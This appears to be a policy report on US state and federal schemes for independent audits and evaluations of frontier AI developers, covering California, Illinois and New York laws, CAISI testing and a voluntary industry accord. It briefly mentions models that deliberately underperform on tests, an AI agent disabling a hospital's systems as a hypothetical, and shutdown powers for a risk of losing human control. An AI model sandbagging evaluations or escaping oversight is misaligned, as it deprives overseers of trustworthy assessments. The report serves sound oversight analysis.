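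The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative told a hearing that AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that a registry without them would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The final text partly addresses this concern by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few are available for frontier models. The objection is a stronger reason to write standards quickly than to leave auditors unregulated, since companies already hire them.

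### SB 813: state-approved verifiers

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier. The agency designates an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) for its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to assess them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text.

An applicant must show its qualifications and tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider the expertise of the applicant's staff, how the applicant handles conflicts of interest and whether it is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but it may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

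Before designing the scheme in detail, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status, taking into account misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity, among other things. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

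Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires a developer to get an audit. AB 1405 regulates people who sell audits, and SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in the state. A developer can also comply with SB 53 without being audited.

SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed according to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq interprets this as a possible mitigating factor for the defendant.

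The effect could go the other way. If a hospital sued after an AI agent disabled its records system, the developer might produce an audit from six months earlier. If the auditor had examined the agent's safeguards and found them sound, the developer could argue that it took reasonable care. If the auditor had warned about the weakness that caused the failure, the hospital would have strong evidence of negligence. The wording refers to performing an audit, not passing one, so a court would still need to look at what the auditor found.

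For now, demand for audits will have to come mostly from elsewhere, such as investors, customers and the Illinois law that requires annual audits from 2028. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the Californian laws are a first step towards future audit requirements. It makes sense to register auditors before requiring audits, because a duty to hire auditors would achieve little if nobody could judge which ones were good.

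### The September order and the November proposals

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to bring forward the agency's deadlines.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and application procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Registry for AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
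| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

Auditors should therefore have about 13 months to register before working without registration becomes illegal. The order directs state agencies but gives nobody a right to sue if the agencies are late. The new deadlines also fall after Newsom leaves office, so meeting them will be up to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra.

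The order also asked the agency to study stronger rules, including one that would require large developers to "embed" IVOs on site for periodic audits and evaluations. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory could examine a model during training, use the company's secure systems and notice changes that a visitor would miss. They could also grow dependent on the company's staff for information and goodwill, and begin to judge problems the way the staff do. If California adopts this rule, it should rotate the evaluators regularly.

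California asked for advice on three other changes: independent verification of safety frameworks and reports, a "kill switch" that IVOs would test, and a wider definition of reportable incidents.

The agency's report, written with advice from four outside experts, came out in November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would need a licence and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could order a model to be shut down immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk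 of losing human control. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime.

Other proposals would shorten the reporting period for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. CalMatters reports that Anthropic was encouraged by the report's approach to independent evaluation, and that Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. None of these proposals is law yet, and legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December 2026.

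Virginia is at an earlier stage. A law it passed in 2026, HB 797, only directs a state commission on technology and science to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A licensing bill could follow in early 2027.

### Who should verify the developers?

Much of the argument for IVOs is about expertise. Few people can test a frontier model well, and governments struggle to hire enough of them. The Commission's evaluation unit, for example, has 36 people. A private organisation can pay more, recruit faster and work for several governments. It can also replace a test as soon as advances in models make it outdated, whereas a legislature may take a year or more to change a statute. SB 813 therefore has the state set the criteria and the IVOs propose the methods.

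The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported both Californian laws, compares AI auditors with the firms that audit company accounts. Those firms stake their reputations on every set of accounts they approve, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. The example is less reassuring than the group suggests, because the market punished Andersen only after the fraud had come out and investors had lost their money. Bankrupting an AI auditor would do little to make up for a catastrophe involving a biological weapon.

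Opponents worry about capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. An evaluator that criticises a developer harshly may not get the next contract, even if its current fee does not depend on the result. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. A new firm with two clients would probably feel this pressure more than METR, which is one of the best-known organisations in the field.

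Auditor shopping is a related problem. SB 813 lets each IVO propose its own methods, so a developer could look for the one with the easiest tests. It could also hire several auditors and show customers only the most favorable report. If each of five competent auditors has an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault, a developer that hires one of them has a 20% chance of getting a clean report. If it quietly hires all five, the chance of getting at least one clean report rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. In practice, good auditors would often miss the same faults, so the true figure would be lower, but hiring several would still improve the developer's chances.

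SB 53 would make it risky for a large developer to hide the other four reports. The developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework and the extent of outside involvement, and a selective summary could count as a misleading statement. A smaller company that builds products on someone else's model has no such duty.

The November report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to IVOs instead of letting developers choose. Of all the proposed changes to the IVO model, this one would improve its credibility the most. It would largely end auditor shopping and remove most of the soft pressure on IVOs, because their next job would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill. The state would need to know enough to match each evaluation with the right IVO, but that takes far fewer specialists than running the tests itself.

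The dispute over legal protection has already changed SB 813. An earlier version would have let state-approved bodies certify AI systems, which could have shielded developers of certified models from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A strong shield would have made the most lenient IVO the most valuable one to hire and left injured people to bear the losses from its mistakes, though supporters can fairly argue that developers need some reward for inviting outside scrutiny. The final wording is a reasonable compromise as long as courts read the audit itself, including its section on limitations, and do not treat its existence as proof of care.

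## Illinois and New York: annual independent audits

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year, which California leaves optional. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). An early version of New York's RAISE Act included a similar requirement, but legislators removed it before passing the bill. DLA Piper (2026) found the three states' laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit requirement.

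### What Illinois requires, and from when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. The $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer applies to the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a big technology group would qualify.

| Duty | Who has it | Start |
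|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement to the state's emergency management agency, naming owners, offices and contacts | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Release report for each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | No separate date |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Annual audit | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later |

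The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the release report is presumably required from that date.

A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty begins on 1 April.

The framework covers the same ten subjects as in California, and the release report has much the same contents. Illinois also requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. Researchers could then use software to collect results from every developer, but the results would still be hard to compare because the law doesn't require developers to run the same tests.

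### What the auditor examines

Levi and colleagues describe the audit as a check on the developer's obligations under the Act, but the enrolled text refers only to "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section covers the framework, the release report, the confidential summaries about models in internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor may still look at how the developer handles incidents, because the framework must cover this and Section 10 requires the developer to comply with its framework.

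The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, the procedures and responsibilities that make staff follow the rules. This includes whether the senior people in charge of compliance have any real power. For example, a head of safety who can delay a launch is a stronger control than one who learns of the launch only when it is announced publicly.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act does not define. A developer that published a report one day late would probably pass, and one that skipped every promised biological test should not. Many cases will be less clear. If a developer commits in its framework to a trial with 50 participants but recruits 30, the auditor has to decide whether the difference is material. For each material deviation, the auditor must explain in the report what happened and why, and include any recommendations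 for improvement.

The Act does not specify what period an audit must cover or set a deadline for completing it. The framework duty and the audit duty also begin on the same day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### Competence, independence and access

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. No state body approves or registers auditors under the Illinois law.

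Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. A developer could not hire an evaluation company it had invested in, for example. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. Section 10 does not expressly stop a consultancy from writing a developer's framework and then auditing the developer against it, which California's law on registered auditors forbids. Section 10 also sets no waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the developer. Professional standards on independence might fill some of these gaps, if an auditor follows them.

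The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The Act does not expressly mention access to the model or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that it needs both to judge whether a documented safeguard is actually in place, but a developer could also argue for refusing them.

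To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since a leaked test for bioweapon skills could be dangerous. But they should not prevent the auditor from keeping notes, because an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding a year later.

### The published report and the penalties

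Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The report must list the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, describe the methods and the kind of information they reviewed, and be signed by the lead auditor. These details let readers distinguish a short audit by a small team from a longer one by a large team.

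The developer may redact the report on much the same grounds as in California, but must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The state authorities can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions for them. This is a weakness, because officials need the sensitive details more than the public does, and the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from disclosure under freedom-of-information law.

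A developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, these fines are small for a large developer. A critical audit carries no automatic penalty, but a published finding that the developer broke its framework would help the attorney general build a case. The Act's penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who signs a careless report faces none.

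The attorneys general of California and New York could also use an Illinois auditor's findings, because both states penalise large developers that break their own frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws as a de facto national standard, and a developer will probably write one framework for all of them.

Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal law instead of the state Act, but the agency may designate a federal law only if that law requires substantially equivalent third-party audits.

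### How a developer can pass with a lenient threshold

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help novices with biological weapons. Without the model, novices complete 20% of the steps in a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills. Under the developer's framework, a model counts as dangerous if it raises that figure to 80%. The developer runs the trial itself, and novices who use the model complete 60% of the steps. A committee reviews the result and approves the release. The developer publishes an accurate summary and discloses that no third-party evaluators took part.

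An auditor can confirm that the framework contains a threshold, the developer tested against it, the committee met, and the summary matches the records. The auditor can properly find substantial compliance even though the model tripled the novices' performance and no outsider has tested it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but a developer can describe a policy of using them only when it sees a need.

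A competitor might set the limit at 50% in its framework and release its model after the novices in its test reach 55%. Its auditor must then report a material deviation, so the competitor gets the worse audit although its model is less dangerous on this measure.

The audit therefore strengthens the incentive California's law already gives developers to promise less. The Illinois law neither requires nor forbids an auditor to criticise a lenient threshold in the report, and the developer chooses next year's auditor.

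### What a check of promises and records can catch

A good reply to this objection is that companies can fall short of their promises in many ways. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. An auditor with the unredacted records can check whether this happened.

An auditor can check some of a developer's claims without running the model. If the developer ran eight tests but its release report mentions only seven, an auditor who compares the report with the test logs will find the eighth, which may have had an alarming result. If the framework commits the developer to a committee review before each release, the auditor can check whether the minutes predate the launch. The auditor can also compare the access list for the model's weights with the developer's public statements, and may find 300 names where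 the developer said only 40 employees could copy them.

The Act leaves the sample size to the auditor, and a larger sample is more likely to reveal a violation. For example, if a developer releases 12 new or substantially modified models in a year and skips its promised review for two of them, an auditor who examines four releases at random has a 58% chance of picking at least one of the two. Examining eight raises the chance to 91%.

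Expecting an audit should also change how developers behave beforehand. Staff keep better records when they expect someone to read them, and a manager who wants to skip a test must consider that the gap may appear in a signed public report. These benefits justify the duty. However, a clean audit means only that the developer appears to have kept its promises, so customers would be wrong to treat it as a certificate of safety.

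### Auditing standards that barely exist

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies have spent decades writing rules on sampling, evidence and independence. Frontier AI auditing has very few such rules. No accepted rule specifies how many test records an auditor should examine, or what evidence is enough to accept a claim that a model did not deliberately underperform in a test. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same developer and disagree about whether it is in substantial compliance.

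The Act does not direct any agency to write the missing standards. Auditors may borrow general rules from accounting and information security. These would help with independence and record-keeping, but much less with judging a test of a model's hacking ability. Brundage and colleagues list high standards among the most urgent needs and warn that audits could otherwise become "a checkbox exercise".

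### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and rely less on the company's own claims.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What a clean result can rule out | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Certain faults in a particular system, if that information is accurate | Yes, as the best of current practice |
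| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Some failings across the company as well as in one system | Yes, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across systems, processes and risks | More than AAL-2, but not all serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | As little as possible on trust | Materially significant deception by the company | No |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. An auditor may need access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and staff for interviews. How much access the auditor needs depends on the level and scope of the audit.

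Deception is hard to rule out because a company could show the auditor one model and sell another, or train a second model that appears in none of its documents. To rule out an undocumented model, an auditor might have to account for nearly all of the company's computing power over several months. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to pay for research that would make such checks practical, followed by early pilots at the leading companies.

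The Illinois audit resembles AAL-2 in its attention to internal controls and unredacted records, but it covers only catastrophic risk and gives the auditor no express right to examine the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Several of their other proposals would fix problems in the Illinois design. Auditors would be able to choose the metrics and criteria, whereas an Illinois auditor can just confirm that the developer met its own. In the biological example, an auditor with that choice could ask whether 80% was a defensible limit. Auditors would judge a company against industry best practice as well as its own policies. Their proposals for protecting independence are standard contract terms that make it harder to shop around for a lenient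 auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and new ways of paying for audits.

They would also have each audit finding state its assumptions and lapse when one of them stopped being true. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and software would monitor faster changes. Under the Illinois law, a report from March could stay on a developer's website as its latest audit until the following year, even if the developer had released three more models since.

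Illinois can start annual audits without waiting for all of this. A check at roughly the level of today's best practice is feasible, and auditors will learn from doing it. But each report should state its level of assurance, because readers may otherwise assume that the auditor has ruled out far more than it has.

### How New York dropped its audit

New York considered a very similar audit a year earlier. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, wanted AI laboratories to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). An early version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, required an annual independent audit and an assessment of internal controls in wording close to what Illinois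 later adopted.

The New York bill lost its audit requirement before the legislature voted on it. Plural Policy's *A 6453* (2025) dates the amended version to 9 June 2025, and legislators passed the bill later that month. The text they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), does not require an audit.

Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated further cuts. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. In December 2025 she proposed replacing the bill's text with a near-verbatim copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState reports that she and Bores compromised on a version that used much of the Californian text but kept some of New York's own rules. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment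 on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rule | Early version | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Yes | Yes | No |
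| Covers models distilled from a frontier model | Yes | Yes, above $5 million in training compute | No special rule |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The rule on test records was dropped with less attention than the audit, but it matters almost as much, because an auditor or state tester who can repeat a developer's test does not have to trust the developer's score. The early version also required safety protocols specific enough for a third party to tell easily whether the developer had followed them. The final laws of New York and Illinois both lack such a requirement, so an auditor may have little to check against.

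### What the RAISE Act now requires

Summaries of the RAISE Act differ, partly because some mix its versions. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives a start date of July 2027 and lists audit obligations. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the Act as having a $100 million threshold for compute costs and covering distilled models. None of this matches the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, under which the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended Act defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold alone and a large frontier developer by the same $500 million in revenue as the other two states.

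The Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Much as in California, developers must publish release reports and a safety framework, and send the state summaries about models in internal use. They must report most critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas Illinois requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A New York regulator therefore has slightly better grounds for rejecting a vague framework.

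DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office's registration portal is already open and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Large developers must file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine them $1,000 for each day a statement is missing.

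DIGIT may write rules to carry out the Act, including additional reporting and publication requirements. It could probably use this power to require developers to describe their tests in more detail. A rule requiring developers to hire auditors would be much harder to defend in court, because the legislature removed that requirement from the bill.

New York has also begun to build its own testing capacity. In November, Hochul launched a state centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computing power from a public-private partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. It has no right to an unreleased model or to a developer's internal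 records. Illinois will have an auditor with access to such records but no laboratory to test released models, so each state lacks a check that would complement its own well.

### The bills to restore the audit

On 15 May 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would require a "third party verifier" to assess each large developer every year. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced on 29 July, has the same text.

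| | Illinois audit | New York bills |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider assesses | Substantial compliance with Section 10, and internal controls | Compliance with the framework, unclear passages in it, the developer's redactions, and statements that conflict with the findings |
| Who may do it | A competent third party; no financial interest on either side | Before 2029, anyone without such an interest; from 2029, only verifiers accredited by the state |
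| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report, published by the developer within 30 days of receiving the report | A summary, published by the verifier within 60 days of finishing the report |
| What the state can see | The redacted report | The unredacted report |
| How long the developer keeps the report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus five years | At least five years |

The New York version is better in most respects. A verifier would have to point out where a framework is too vague to check, which would give developers less reason to make vague promises. The verifier would also check redactions, since nobody outside the company can otherwise tell whether a redacted paragraph hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Finally, the verifier would publish the summary, so the developer could not choose the most flattering findings.

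DIGIT would have until 1 July 2028 to write rules on accreditation, the access developers must give, and the minimum contents of a report. It could also bar a verifier's staff from joining a developer for a time after leaving the verifier. Two advantages of the Illinois model are that the public gets a redacted copy of the whole report and that the auditor must examine internal controls. Neither state would require the auditor or verifier to test a model, and a verifier under the New York bills could still approve a developer that followed a clear but lenient threshold.

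Neither bill has become law. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists no action on the Senate bill after its referral to the Committee on Internet and Technology on the day Gounardes introduced it. The Assembly bill went to the Committee on Science and Technology. The current legislative session ends with the year, so supporters would have to reintroduce either bill if it has not passed by then.

A more ambitious bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, appeared in November. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that it would require annual outside safety audits and make a senior officer certify the developer's filings. It would also cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. Fines would reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could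 cost $90 million. Fines that large would give even the largest developers reason to fix problems found in one audit before the next.

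## United States federal government: voluntary testing and pending bills

The state laws have no federal counterpart, and no federal statute requires developers to have frontier models evaluated before release. Federal testers examine models only when the developer agrees. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to show some models to the government early, and six companies promised in September to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

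Some published accounts of these measures are misleading. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026), an entry in a database of technology rules, lists the government's testing agreements as an adopted "testing requirement", though they cover only companies that chose to sign. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the June order gives the government access 30 days before a public release, but the order refers to an earlier release to selected partners. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the September accord "mandates" four layers of controls, although the same article calls the accord a voluntary commitment.

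### What CAISI tests, and with what access

The main federal tester is CAISI, a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. It made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but Meta is in neither group of companies.

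The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate a model before public release, reassess it afterward and do research with the developer. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI looks for capabilities and risks that matter to national security. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, lists red-teaming and attempts to bypass a model's safety systems among CAISI's methods. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI can also test in classified settings, where people with security clearances could, for instance, compare a model's answers about weapons with secret information. Specialists from other agencies take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

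By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST's announcement gives no minimum testing time and no list of required tests, so one evaluation could last a weekend and another a month.

Carvao reports that CAISI's earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. No law required them to take part or to patch anything. NIST describes the purpose of this work as "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can also release a model unchanged after seeing an alarming result.

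### A small budget and no permanent director

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. If CAISI did most of its 40 evaluations in the 20 months after its first agreements, it finished about two a month. At that rate, a $10 million budget would allow just over $400,000 per evaluation if the centre spent money on nothing else.

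In April the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. The centre was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The agreements and the draft legislation use the older name.

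In November AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress had started asking why. Two former officials also told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. AP found no altered report, but outsiders cannot check for changes while the centre publishes nothing.

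Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test has 600 questions on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose but still answered it. This is more worrying than the scores, since many correct answers in chemistry are harmless. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers can't train their models on it.

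### The June order and its secret threshold

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The final version allows 30 days for the government's review, down from 90 in the previous version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Trump had cancelled an event with technology executives in May because he disliked the earlier text. He told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

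The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up the process. They had to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

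The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The aim is to strengthen critical infrastructure. For example, a power company with early access could use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in its systems before attackers had anything as good.

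Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, and to the public on 1 May. The government's access would begin on 30 January at the earliest. If the 30 days ran up to the public launch, as JURIST's account implies, access would begin on 1 April, a month after the banks and power companies received the model. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only a week.

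Under state law, a developer can calculate for itself whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations, but under the order it has to ask the government whether a model is "covered". Testing ability directly avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, and keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass it. However, outsiders cannot check whether the order's threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it equally to every company. The threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at cyberattacks would not be covered.

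The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, though Congress could still create one. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs a bipartisan congressional group on AI, criticised the order because companies could still release powerful models under it.

The White House had finalised the framework by 4 August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it. The coalition had a good case, because the order calls for limits on how the government may use the models it receives, and nobody outside the process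 can see those limits until the White House publishes the framework. The limits matter because one of the agencies involved is an intelligence service that could have its own uses for a hacking tool. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warned against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone.

### The September accord

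On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among the six companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

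Under the accord, each company "should" adopt four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside check, for which the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".
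4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

The outsider assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which is closer to an audit of the company than to a test of the model. A company could hire an accounting firm to confirm that its monitoring software raises an alarm when it should, without ever letting an outsider test how well the model hacks. The "or" in "auditor or evaluator" lends some support to this reading.

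The accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards for their own assessments. CNBC (2026) lists other unanswered questions, including who will fund the outside assessors, how much they may see and to whom they will report. The administration has not explained how it will monitor whether the companies keep their commitments.

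The signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is firmer than "should". They also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. A company that now opposes an audit bill will have to explain why it objects to a duty it has called "critical".

The accord also marks a change in the government's attitude toward evaluators. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that administration officials had been suspicious of them because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development.

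### Who pays the evaluators, and what they get to see

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged earlier in September to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic's first partner is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. They will have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic will pay for their work.

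NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. The two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not mention the possible conflict of interest. A firm that earns money from a developer's success might not count as independent under the EU Code. Anthropic thinks funding should eventually come from the government or a common pool. It has acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

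METR, the best-known nonprofit evaluator, does not take payment from AI companies. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff. When OpenAI asked for an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a contractor conducted it.

Donations do not free METR from every pressure from AI companies. METR has disclosed that it depends on companies for early access to unreleased models and for free use of their products, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts staff of AI companies, and that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with such staff. Disclosing these ties counts in METR's favour, because readers can take them into account.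 The disclosures also show that experts without ties would be hard to find in a field of a few dozen organisations.

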